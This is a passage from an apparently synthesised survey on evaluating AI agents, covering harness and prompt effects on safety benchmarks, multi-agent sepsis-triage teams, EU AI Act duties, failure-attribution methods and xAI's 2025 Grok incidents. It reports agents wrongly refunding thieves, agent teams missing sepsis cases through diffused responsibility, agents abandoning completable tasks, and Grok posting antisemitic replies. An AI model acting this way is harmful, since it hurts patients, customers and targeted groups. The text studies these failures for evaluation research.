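| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

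Changing the format also changed the scoring method. Software checked the multiple-choice answers against a key, while another language model judged the open-ended ones, so these differences may partly reflect how strict the judge was. The ranking of the models can also change with the format. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 did best with multiple-choice questions and Opus with open-ended ones.

In a second near-null result from the same experiment, the overall score hardly changed when a harness gave the whole question to three separate calls and then combined the responses. Half the answers came from this harness. With multiple choice, 772 of 1,100 answers were safe or correct with the harness, and the same number without it. With open questions, the totals were 837 with it and 843 without it.

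Gringras then put the options back into the map-reduce sub-questions and ran five models on 200 questions each, drawn from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Across the five models, 854 of 1,000 answers were safe without a harness, 681 with ordinary map-reduce and 784 with the options restored, a recovery of about 60% of the loss. The recovery was 91% for Opus and zero for Llama.

The 60% is a rough estimate of what the format contributed, because the restored version also included an instruction to consider the options. The other 40% could come from context that the sub-questions still lacked or from the splitting itself, and the experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

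The refund shop's customers don't send multiple-choice questions, but a harness that drops answer options could also drop other parts of a request, such as the rule about gift cards. Map-reduce doesn't have to drop them. On 50 bias questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's version lost 28 points, while a version built with the LangChain framework, which also passes on the original question, lost 4.

The instructions inside a harness can matter more than its structure. In another experiment, Gringras compared three harnesses that each made four model calls and differed only in how forcefully they told the model to look for problems. The mildest instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. The most forceful instructions to look for bias lowered it in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. With those instructions, the models replied that the answer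 was unknown on 31.6% of questions whose passage contained it, up from 9.4%. Forceful instructions to look for misconceptions, however, raised TruthfulQA scores in all six.

A single safety score covering all four benchmarks would be hard to trust. Gringras estimates its reliability at 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The score could be worthless for ranking or quite good, so a company shouldn't base a decision to release a model on it. The benchmarks also score only what a model writes, so their scores are weak evidence of how often an agent would take a harmful action, such as paying the thief.

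### One instruction, three models

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make the general argument by writing the behaviour of a deployed system as $B = f(M, S, C)$, where $M$ is the model's weights, $S$ is everything built around them, including the prompt, and $C$ is the context, meaning the users, the tasks and the people who supervise the system. If one clinic passes patients' questions straight to a model, and another makes the same model ask about medications and allergies before it recommends anything, the two systems behave differently, but testing the weights alone could not reveal the difference.

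The argument is valid, but it doesn't show how large the differences are in practice. If $S$ and $C$ hardly affected behaviour, a test of the model would still be a good guide.

Vishwarupe and colleagues looked for evidence in two places, starting with an audit of 16 well-known benchmarks. Two people coded the benchmarks for eight properties that matter when someone uses a system, such as whether it asks for missing information. None of the benchmarks scored whether a response helps the user check it, and only τ-bench got even partial credit for letting the user steer how the model reaches an answer. The audit shows that benchmarks leave these things out, but it can't show that including them would have changed the scores.

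They then gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical questions with each of four system prompts, producing 180 transcripts. Only the prompt changed. Two coders who didn't know which prompt the model had received scored each response from 0 to 2. These are the average scores for helping the user verify the answer, on the 12 questions that left out something important:

| System prompt | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
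|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask for missing details first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| State confidence, assumptions and ways to check | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The last prompt asks directly for the behaviour being scored. With it, Claude showed the behaviour every time, GPT-4o's average score didn't change, and Llama scored higher with the plain prompt. A developer who tested this safety instruction only on Claude and expected the same effect on the other two models would be badly wrong.

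With 12 responses per cell, only Claude's improvement is statistically clear. It is also surprising that a direct request had no effect on GPT-4o. In an example conversation in the same paper, GPT-4o responds to that prompt by stating its confidence, its assumptions and several ways to check the answer. The example was not part of the blinded study, but it suggests that GPT-4o can follow the instruction. Researchers should rule out a fault in the set-up before treating the lack of effect as a fixed trait of the model.

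Vishwarupe and colleagues also propose a rule that evidence from one level, such as the model, gives only an upper bound for claims about a higher level, such as the deployed system. If this means a system can't do better than its model did in testing, their own results contradict it, since Claude's score rose from 0.42 to 2.00 with a different prompt. A returns tool that rejects unknown cards likewise makes the shop safer than its model. A bare model's score, good or bad, therefore doesn't settle whether a system is safe.

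### Eight coders and a manager

Even a test of one complete agent can cover too little when several agents work together. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single coding agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all using the same model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, one for each coder.

One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so catching 27 of them costs at least $1,445 per patient. No program can meet both goals, so the agents have to choose between them. The other task was to build a news recommender that attracts many views while avoiding misinformation. The articles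 supplied make it impossible to do both fully.

Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team's safety score was than the single agent's. The sepsis score is the percentage of cases caught, and the news score is the percentage of recommended articles that aren't misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
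|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 3.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 16.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | 12.0 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 14.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 13.8 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. So a small gap on one task doesn't guarantee a small gap on another, and tests of the single agent wouldn't have predicted either gap.

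On average, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than a team did. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams generally did these things less, and adjusting for all three reduced the difference to 4 points.

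This explanation works much less well for the news recommender, where the same adjustment reduced the gap only from 12 points to 10. It also doesn't prove cause and effect, because the researchers assigned the team structure at random but only observed who checked.

Each coder had received one part of the program to write, and Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that staying within an assigned task is often sensible. The single agent is too small a unit here because every coder can do its own part acceptably and the finished program can still send patients home with sepsis.

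A team's lower safety score isn't always simply a mistake. A program that catches fewer cases also spends less, so the teams were partly striking a different balance between catching cases and staying within budget. The study takes the single agent's balance as the standard, though most people would agree that missing sepsis is worse than going over budget.

Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file. This raised the average sepsis score by 32 points over the ordinary team, more than enough to match a single agent. On the news task it recovered about 8 of the 12 points, while making one coder responsible without written requirements recovered only 1 or 2. All the models were from one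 company, so other models may respond differently.

The refund shop could have the same problem if it used one agent to check customers' identities and another to issue payments. Each might pass every test alone while assuming that the other had checked the card. A safety claim therefore has to cover the two agents together, including which one is responsible for what.

### Model duties and system duties in the EU

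The European Union's AI Act attaches duties to both the model and the system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who has to meet the duties for models such as those behind most agents. When one company develops a model and another builds a system with it, the first keeps the model duties and the second has the system duties, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A company that puts its own model into its own product has both sets of duties.

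An exception applies if the developer has explicitly excluded the EU market. A company that uses the model in the EU anyway then becomes its provider and takes on the model duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

A company can also take on model duties by modifying a model. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rule of thumb for a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A company that can't find out the original figure can instead use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose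 models. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it expects companies to exceed these thresholds only in exceptional circumstances.

Rewriting a prompt or replacing a harness uses no training compute, so if the refund shop does either, the developer of model A keeps the model duties and the shop is responsible for whatever the Act requires of a system like its own. This division makes sense in one respect, because the developer knows how it trained the model and the shop knows what its agent is for.

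But the rule of thumb is a poor measure of how much an agent's abilities have changed. Better prompts, harnesses and other elicitation techniques can improve performance as much as a large increase in training compute, so a company could make a model far more capable in practice while staying well below a threshold based only on training. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the wider test of significant change applies case by case. But that test covers changes to the model, and a new harness doesn't change the weights. This leaves much of the responsibility with the developer, who has to anticipate what other companies will build.

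The split also means the developer may never see the shop's policy text, and the shop won't see the training data. *AI Safety Evaluations Need to Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) argues that parts supplied by different companies can reinforce or counteract each other, and that auditors should examine whole systems as well as models.

The shop can still use the developer's safety report to rule out a model that is too easily fooled or too capable of something dangerous. But to claim that its own agent won't pay thieves, it has to test that agent with requests from pretend thieves, using the real policy text, harness and returns tool. It should repeat the test after changing any of these, even though such a change wouldn't make it the provider of a new model.

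## When an agent fails, which part caused it?

Suppose the refund shop tests its agent with pretend thieves, and in one run the agent refunds a water bottle to a card the customer has never used. The log shows that the agent looked up the order, accepted the new card without checking the profile, and then called the returns tool. The agent seems to have gone wrong when it accepted the card.

This doesn't tell the shop what to change. The policy text may not mention new cards, or the harness may have cut the rule from a long context. The agent may never have opened the refunds folder. The model may have been given a clear rule and failed to follow it. The returns tool could also have rejected the card, whatever the model did. Finding the step that went wrong is a separate problem from finding the part of the configuration that explains it, and most research so far is about steps.

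### Naming the step from the log

The standard test is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It has 184 logs of failed runs by teams of agents. 126 come from teams that a program assembled, and these average about nine steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team, and average about 52 steps. Three experts marked the "decisive error" in each log.

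The definition is counterfactual. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. An error at step $t$ of a failed run is decisive if replacing that action with a correct one, while keeping the earlier steps fixed and adjusting the later ones accordingly, changes $Z$ from 1 to 0. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts.

In 2025, language models that read these logs named the responsible agent 53.5% of the time at best, and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model map which steps used the results of earlier ones, trace suspicious events backwards and forwards through this map, and then choose the agent and step responsible. This method finds the right agent in 72.3% of the 184 logs and the right step in 52.7%, the highest step score among recent methods tested on the full set.

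The step that caused a failure is harder to find in longer logs. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) presents a method that selects the steps that led to the final answer and shortens the rest. It identifies the correct step in up to 46.7% of the Who&When logs, but in at most 23.6% of the logs in LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 logs that average 156 steps.

These scores measure a combination of model and method, just as an agent's score does. On the 58 long Who&When logs, Luo and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 3% of the decisive steps when it received each log all at once, 33% with their method and 36% with a rival one. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 39% on long logs from prompting frontier models directly, though apparently on only 28 logs, so a single log changes the score by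 3.6 percentage points.

Zheng and colleagues also suggest that small models' internal activations contain more information about the error than their answers do. On short logs, Qwen 2.5 7B identified the right step 14% of the time with the best of three prompts, while a simple classifier that used the model's activations got 48%. But the classifier was trained on other labelled logs from the same benchmark, so some of its accuracy may come from learning where annotators tend to place the error.

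### Is there always one wrong step?

Some of the low accuracy comes from the labels. The three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the 184 logs, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their annotations. They also judged what a correction would have done without running it. The definition makes this easier by assuming that the later steps would go right, but a real agent that gets step 5 right may make a new mistake at step 7.

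A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids this problem by creating the failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), its developers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, which produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. On 300 of its text logs, the method from Deng and colleagues finds the right step 80.3% of the time, compared with 52.7% on the older logs with the same model. More certain labels probably account for part of the difference, but the inserted errors may also be easier to spot because they interrupt runs that were otherwise going well. Even a single reading of the whole log found the right step 69.7% of the time.

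Many natural failures may have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) searched 596 failed runs from τ-bench for a database change after which the task could no longer be completed. They found one in only 66 runs (11%), and in about 2% of the runs on the benchmark's online-shop tasks. In most of the other runs, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task could still be completed.

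Such a failure is conventionally labelled at the point where the agent gave up, which is near the end. A rule that always names the last step, without reading the logs, is therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on some collections. On failures whose decisive step could be confirmed by replay, the same rule does little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that doesn't read the logs. When a customer of the refund shop never gets her refund, there may be no harmful action to find, only many points at which the agent could have continued.

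### Changing one step and running the rest again

An engineer who can rerun the agent can try a different action and see what it leads to. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, June 2026) gives a procedure for this.

1. Record the run, including the exact state from which the model chose each action.
2. Pick a step and keep everything before it as it was.
3. Draw a new action at that step from the same model, given the same state.
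4. Let the agent continue to the end and score the outcome.
5. Repeat this many times, and compare the share of bad outcomes with the recorded run, with a confidence interval for the difference.

The engineer can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model from that step onwards. Resampling the action is the basic operation because it changes only the model's random choice.

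The results need careful interpretation, because redrawing a step also redraws the steps that follow it. Suppose the model accepts an unknown card 40% of the time and always makes the payment after accepting. Redrawing the payment step leaves all the outcomes bad. Redrawing the decision to accept the card lowers the share of bad outcomes to 40%, but so does redrawing the earlier order lookup, because the agent then has to make the decision again. The harmless lookup therefore appears to matter as much as the decision.

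Shah therefore blames the latest step at which redrawing still has a statistically clear effect, and calls it the point of commitment. Here the rule correctly picks the decision. But it can go wrong if the agent rereads its decision before paying and catches the mistake one time in ten. The latest step with an effect is then the rereading, and whether an engineer blames that or the decision depends on running enough repeats to detect the small effect. Shah's rule can also differ from Who&When's labels even though both methods are sound, because the rule finds the last chance to avoid the failure and the labels mark the earliest error whose correction would have avoided it.

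Redrawing also detects only failures due to chance. If the policy text never mentions new cards and the model accepts them every time, no redraw will make the run succeed, so no step will have an effect. That result suggests that the shop should try changing parts instead of examining steps.

Shah checked the method on two small simulations with known answers. In a three-step process where the middle step decides the outcome, the method picked the middle step. In the other simulation, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and testing one step at a time gives those steps too much total credit. Shah instead used Shapley values, which average a step's effect over every order in which the steps could be added. The method credited the two steps with 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step with about 0. The exact answers are 0.455, 0.455 and 0. These checks show that the arithmetic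 works, but neither simulation involves a language model, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method works on a real agent.

### Repairs and lucky reruns

An engineer can also try to correct a step instead of redrawing it. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) have a language model write three small corrections to each suspect step, and count the step as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. They report repairing 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%).

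Only 201 of those repairs are on programming tasks, where the researchers could execute the corrected version. For the other 354, on maths, web search and medical browsing, a model predicted whether the correction would have worked. Even a successful correction shows only that changing a step could have saved the run, and something else may have caused the failure.

A rerun may also succeed by chance. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) restarted 536 failed runs from the beginning, unchanged, with the model's temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. The same failure recurred only 68% of the time. This rose to 81% when they replayed the recorded history up to a chosen point and let the agent continue from there. Full reruns repaired at most 6.9% of the failures, even with three attempts each, so most full reruns that did not reproduce the original failure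 failed in a different way.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a placebo to control for luck. Its agents do back-office work for a simulated online retailer, including refunds and product recalls. A second model reads the log of a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software restores the retailer's database to its state at that step, executes the new action, and lets the original agent finish the task five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action, which serves as the placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

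The placebo matters because replaying the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step led to success 27.7% of the time, even though the researchers had chosen failures that tended to recur. After subtracting the placebo's success rate, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. No difference between any two models was statistically clear, and five of the 62 failures were not fixed by any model.

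In one of these runs, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email. Nine models replaced the email at step 43, which raised the success rate by 60 to 80 points. Two others had the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised it by 60 points. A benchmark that accepts only one step as correct would count one of these repairs as wrong, though both work. More generally, the model that most often chose the same step as the others, GPT-6 Astra, ranked only eighth at repairing failures.

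Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a claim blaming a failure on something in an agent's history should come with a rerun. The evaluator freezes the agent partway through, changes only the part of the history that supposedly caused the failure, and lets the agent continue. Someone who only reads the log can't tell a cause from something that happened alongside it. A general method of reading logs would be acceptable if it had first been checked against cases tested this way.

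In one experiment, the same wrong claim appeared either as the model's own earlier thought or as a message from a user or tool. The model's rate of explicit corrections was 23 to 93 percentage points higher when the claim came from a user or tool. Someone reading the log who blamed the claim's content would have missed the effect of its source.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also want evidence that the frozen state is faithful to the original run. None of the earlier methods they examined includes a measurement of this. In a test without a language model, they restored copies of 24 saved states. The copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run for 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files omitted the random number generator's position, and restoring it removed every difference.

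The argument is right about what counts as proof, though it may require more precision than most engineers need. The differences in that test never changed the final result. Some real failures also can't be rerun, because the shop can't take back an email or a payment. Reading the log takes little effort and can narrow 50 steps to a few possible causes, which reruns can then test.

### From steps to parts

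Even correctly identifying the step that caused a failure doesn't show which part of the agent's configuration was responsible. In the automatically assembled Who&When teams, every agent ran on GPT-4o. Tracing an error to the web-browsing agent identifies a role with its own prompt and tools, but can't show whether a better prompt or a better model would have prevented the error.

*Co-Harness* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is a system that sorts failures by part. A language model reads failed runs and assigns each one to an ambiguous prompt, a badly described tool, a missing skill, a fault in the control loop or a memory problem. If none of these fits, it attributes the failure to the agent's own model. It then proposes a change to the harness, which in this paper includes the prompt and skills. The system keeps the change only if reruns do better on the targeted failures and no worse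 elsewhere.

The reruns test whether a change helps, but they don't confirm the diagnosis, because a change to one part can make up for a weakness in another. If the shop adds a check to its returns tool and the thieves stop getting paid, the original tool may still have been fine for a more careful model. This stage also never tries a different model, so the model is identified as the cause only by ruling out the other parts.

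In a swap test, the shop can replace any part of the agent and see whether the failures go away. It compares failure rates over many runs, so it doesn't need to replay a single run exactly. It does need a replacement for the part, which is easiest to get when the agent used to work and the shop has kept the old version of each part.

### 2%, 6%, 4% and 30%

Suppose the shop installs a new model and a new policy prompt in the same week, and failed refunds rise from 2% to 30%. The engineers then test the old model with the new prompt, and the new model with the old prompt, on the same requests.

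| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 6% |
| New model | 4% | 30% |

Lawyers often ask whether a harm would have happened "but for" some act. If the shop restores the old prompt, failures fall from 30% to 4%. If it restores the old model instead, they fall to 6%. Both changes therefore count as causes under this test, and the engineer who wrote the prompt and the one who chose the model can each attribute most of the failures to the other's change.

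They are both right, and their claims cover many of the same failures. Of 1,000 requests, 300 fail with the new prompt and new model, and 40 fail with the old prompt and new model, so at least 260 of the 300 would have succeeded with the old prompt. By the same reasoning, at least 240 would have succeeded with the old model. At least 200 of the 300 would therefore have succeeded with either change alone.

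Shapley values avoid counting them twice. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for dividing what a group earns among its members. If the prompt changes first, the failure rate goes from 2% to 6% and then to 30%, so the prompt adds 4 points and the model 24. If the model changes first, the rate goes from 2% to 4% and then to 30%, so the model adds 2 points and the prompt 26. Averaging the two orders gives

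$$\text{prompt} = \frac{4 + 26}{2} = 15, \qquad \text{model} = \frac{24 + 2}{2} = 13.$$

These add up to 28 points, the whole increase, but they don't measure the damage each change does by itself. The prompt alone adds 4 points and the model alone adds 2. The other 22 come from the interaction and appear only when both changes are present. The Shapley rule assigns 11 of them to each side, but this equal split is only a convention. Dividing the 22 in proportion to the separate effects, 4 to 2, would give the prompt about 18.7 points in total and the model about 9.3, which also add up to 28.

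The interaction remains when failure is measured in odds instead of percentage points. If each change multiplied the odds of failure by the same factor regardless of the other part, the two together would produce a failure rate of about 12%, well below 30%.

"The new prompt and the new model work badly together" is therefore a better diagnosis than any split of the blame between them. It also suggests writing a prompt for the new model. That might do better than restoring the old prompt, which leaves 4% of refunds failing, or the old model, which leaves 6%. The engineers should read the failed runs in the bottom right cell to find out why the two clash. Perhaps the new prompt tells the agent to confirm every detail, and the new model follows this so literally that it never issues the refund.

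With 100 runs of each combination, the margin of error on the 22 points is about 11 either way, so the engineers would know that the combination was the main problem, but they couldn't tell the 2% from the 4%. The number of combinations doubles with each part that changes, so if the shop had also replaced its harness and refunds folder in the same week, a full test would have needed 16 combinations.

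A shop that wants to explain one strange run can combine the two approaches. It restores the state just before the agent accepted the thief's card and runs each model from there many times, then does the same with each prompt. This shows which parts affect that decision, but not what a different model or prompt would have changed earlier in the run.

### Grok's posts in 2025

xAI, the company that develops the chatbot Grok, twice in 2025 blamed alarming posts on the instructions and code around its model. In May, Grok's account on X began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

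In July, the account praised Hitler and made other antisemitic remarks. In its apology, xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot and said that the update, which was active for 16 hours, was independent of the underlying language model. According to xAI, the update had added outdated instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering and one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI said it found the responsible lines through "ablations", which means removing parts and seeing what changes. This is a kind of swap test, but the statement included no results.

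The claim that the cause was independent of the model could mean that the model hadn't changed, so something else must have changed its behaviour. To support this, xAI would have had to run the same model on the same posts many times, with and without the added lines, and show that the antisemitic replies largely disappeared without them. It may well have done this. That result would show that the lines passed the "but for" test with that model.

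The claim could also mean that the model contributed nothing. No experiment on one model can show that, so xAI would have had to give the same lines and posts to other models. If those models also praised Hitler, the instructions would be a sufficient explanation. If they answered rudely but never praised Hitler, most of the effect would come from the combination of model and instructions, like the shop's 22 points, and removing the lines would leave a model that might react just as badly to some other instruction. Such replies could be rare, so the test would have to be large. Even 3,000 runs without an antisemitic reply would show only that the rate was probably below about one in 1,000.

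The posts Grok was answering were another possible cause, because xAI said the instructions had made Grok susceptible to extremist views in those posts. TechCrunch reported that the historian Angus Johnston objected, pointing to a widely shared case in which Grok introduced antisemitism into a thread with no earlier bigoted post. If he was right, Grok could fail without an extremist post to answer. The instructions may still have been necessary, and xAI could have tested this by running the bot on harmless threads with and without them.

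xAI's explanation of the May incident is easier to believe without such tests. An instruction to give a particular response on a topic is the sort of plain request that tends to have a similar effect on many models. "Reflect the tone of the post" is much vaguer, and how far a model goes in following it depends more on the model.

### Cause and responsibility

In both incidents, the cause made little difference to who was responsible, because xAI trained the model, wrote the instructions, ran the account and decided who could change the prompt. Tracing the failure to the prompt still helps engineers fix it. xAI said that the change in May had bypassed its review process for prompts, but a company can be at fault for a weak review process even if an employee acted without permission.

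The difference between cause and blame is clearer when several organisations are involved. Blame depends on facts that no swap test measures, such as who could have foreseen the problem, who could easily have prevented it, and what each had promised. The Shapley values of 15 and 13 in the shop's case therefore don't mean that the shop is 54% to blame for the failed refunds and the model's developer 46%. If the developer had warned its customers to retest their prompts and the shop had ignored the warning, most people would hold the shop responsible for all 28 points. If the developer had replaced a hosted model without telling anyone, most people would blame the developer for much more, although the four failure rates would be the same. Legal duties needn't match either the causes or the moral blame.

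Under the "but for" test, things that nobody would blame also count as causes. For example, there would be no failed refunds without customers. Omissions can count too, such as not adding a check to the returns tool, but whether that omission is a fault depends on whether someone should have added one.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present *DCFA*, another method for finding the decisive step, and warn against using its results to automate judgement or accountability. The warning is sensible because such methods often pick the wrong step, but even a perfect method wouldn't settle who is accountable. If it proved that the developer's overnight update caused Mei Davis's refund to fail, the shop would still owe her the money.

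## How should an evaluator choose the unit, design the test and report it?

The unit of analysis should follow from the decision the result will inform, and it is usually whatever differs between the options. If the refund shop is choosing between two models for its own harness, only the model differs, so the model is the unit. If it is choosing between two finished agents, their models, prompts and harnesses all differ, so the unit is the whole system.

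The evaluator also has to decide where the conclusion must hold:

| Decision | Unit | Where the conclusion must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Which refund policy text should the shop use? | Prompt | The shop's own agent |
| Should it install the refunds folder? | Skill bundle | The shop's own agent, with its usual library |
| Which model should it put in its agent? | Model | The shop's own harness |
| Which model should a leaderboard rank first? | Model | Many harnesses |
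| Which finished agent should it buy? | System | The shop's own customers |
| Is its agent safe to release? | System | The shop's own customers, including thieves |

### Four kinds of comparison

Zhu and colleagues ask evaluators to declare two things before they compare any scores: the candidate boundary, around either a model or a complete system, and the condition policy, which states what happens to everything outside that boundary. The evaluator either keeps those conditions the same for every candidate or varies them according to a list written in advance. Combining two candidates with two policies gives four comparison classes:

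| Candidate | Other conditions stay the same | Other conditions vary as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which model does better in this reference agent? | Does the result hold with other harnesses, prompts or budgets? |
| System | Which agent does better under common rules? | Does the result hold with, for example, other search results or budgets? |

Any other important difference between the runs is a confound. If model A's runs happen to have a limit of 50 steps and model B's have a limit of 100, the scores can't support a conclusion about the models.

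Zhu and colleagues want evaluators to answer four questions before reporting a score:

1. Is the candidate a model in a reference agent, or a complete agent?
2. Which components stay fixed, which belong to the candidate, and which vary on purpose?
3. Is the result about one set of conditions, or about robustness across several?
4. Which other results have compatible candidates and conditions?

They also oppose merging the four classes into one ranking. One model may perform best in the reference agent while a different model powers the best finished product, and both results can be correct. They list only models and systems as candidates, but an evaluator can use the same questions for a policy text or a skill bundle by treating the model as one of the test conditions.

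### What moves when the boundary moves

The same component can be a test condition in one study and part of the candidate in another.

**Prompts.** The shop's refund policy is part of the task, so every candidate should receive it. The agent's developer chooses the worked examples, planning routines and instructions for recovering from errors. An evaluator comparing models gives every model the same ones, while an evaluator comparing systems lets each developer write its own. Changing these instructions is therefore a way to test a model's robustness, but when the unit is the whole system, the change creates a different system to evaluate.

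**Memory.** When a conversation outgrows the context window, one harness may drop the oldest messages and another may summarise them. If the dropped messages include the customer's order number, the harness caused the loss, not the model. An evaluator comparing models therefore needs to use the same memory policy for all of them, but in a comparison of whole systems, better memory management is a legitimate advantage.

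**Tool parsing.** OpenAI's strict mode for tool calls requires a tool's description to mark every field as required, and Google's Gemini accepts only part of the usual description format, so the shop might have to describe its returns tool differently to two models. An evaluator comparing models should keep the description's meaning the same, publish the translation, and repair malformed calls by the same rule for every model. If the comparison is between systems, each developer can handle descriptions and repairs as it likes.

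**Live web access.** BrowseComp tests web research without a fixed collection of pages, so two models may see different evidence. BrowseComp-Plus supplies a fixed collection, so it is better for comparing models. An evaluator can compare whole systems on the live web, and may count an agent's own search service as part of the system being tested. The web remains a test condition, so every system needs the same access rules.

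### Two models in two harnesses

The smallest design that can reveal an interaction between model and harness tests two models with each of two harnesses. Three of the four combinations are not enough, because additive effects can fit any three scores exactly.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran agents that improve a program for predicting late flights. The score is the chance that the finished program rates a late flight as more likely to be late than an on-time one. These are averages for two of their harnesses, from 47 to 52 runs per combination that followed the task's rules:

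| | GLM-5.3 Flash | GLM-5.3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 73.61% | 75.13% | 1.52 |
| OpenCode | 74.00% | 74.55% | 0.55 |

The larger model's gain was 0.97 points greater in pi than in OpenCode. The standard error of this difference is 0.29 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It is less certain that the harnesses change order, because that requires a clear lead in each direction and OpenCode's lead with the smaller model is only about two standard errors. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the same programs on flights from a later year, even the difference in gains was no longer statistically clear.

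Two runs of the same combination differed by about 1.5 points on average, so one run per cell would have been almost useless. Detecting an interaction takes about twice as many runs per cell as detecting an equally large gap between two cells, because the estimate includes the noise of four averages instead of two. By the rule of thumb that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use, detecting an interaction of 0.97 points would take about 37 runs per cell. All the runs were on one task, so a claim about coding in general would need many more tasks.

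*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* recommends using the same tasks, task order, execution environment, scoring script, model settings and stopping rules in every cell. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as an equal budget, because giving two harnesses the same number of tokens is a different test from giving them the same amount of money. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that in one comparison the same job cost $0.08 per run in pi and $1.86 in Claude Code, mostly because the provider reused much less of Claude Code's input from its cache.

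### How much noise to expect

The report should give the score in every cell so that readers can calculate main effects and variance shares themselves. They can't recover the cell scores from those summaries.

Because runs of the same task are correlated, an evaluator should calculate margins of error with the task as the independent case. A simple method is to draw tasks at random with replacement, keep all the runs of each drawn task together, recalculate the results, and repeat a few thousand times. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), 468 pairs of runs per model (13 repeats of 36 tasks) gave only as much information as about 38 to 195 independent pairs, depending on the model and the measure.

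Giving every candidate the same tasks lets the evaluator compare them task by task, which makes much smaller gaps detectable. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), which has 84 programming tasks and 16 attempts per model on each, the smallest gap the test could reliably detect was typically 9.2 points with this pairing and 18.3 without it.

The noise is smaller if the evaluator only wants to know whether a result would repeat on the same tasks. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), 93 of 128 tasks had the same outcome in all eight runs. The score therefore had a standard deviation of 1.01 points between repeats, compared with 1.75 if every run had been an independent draw with the same chance of success.

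Evaluators should compare the number of ranking reversals with the number that noise would produce. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four models in five harnesses on 156 customer-service cases at a simulated bank. Qwen3.8-flash-next came first, with 93.6% of cases correct, when a second call to the same model reviewed its actions, but last, with 82.1%, when it had to search for the bank's rules instead of having them in its context.

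The changes in rank are weaker evidence of an interaction than they appear. Across all pairs of models and harnesses, the order changes in 19 of 60 comparisons, but we would expect about 30 changes if the four models were equally good and only independent noise separated them. Huyut's direct test for an interaction gave a p-value of 0.07, which means that chance would produce an interaction at least this large about 7% of the time if none existed. Huyut treats the changes in rank as a warning about relying on one harness, and they support little more than that.

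### Disclose the harness or lock it?

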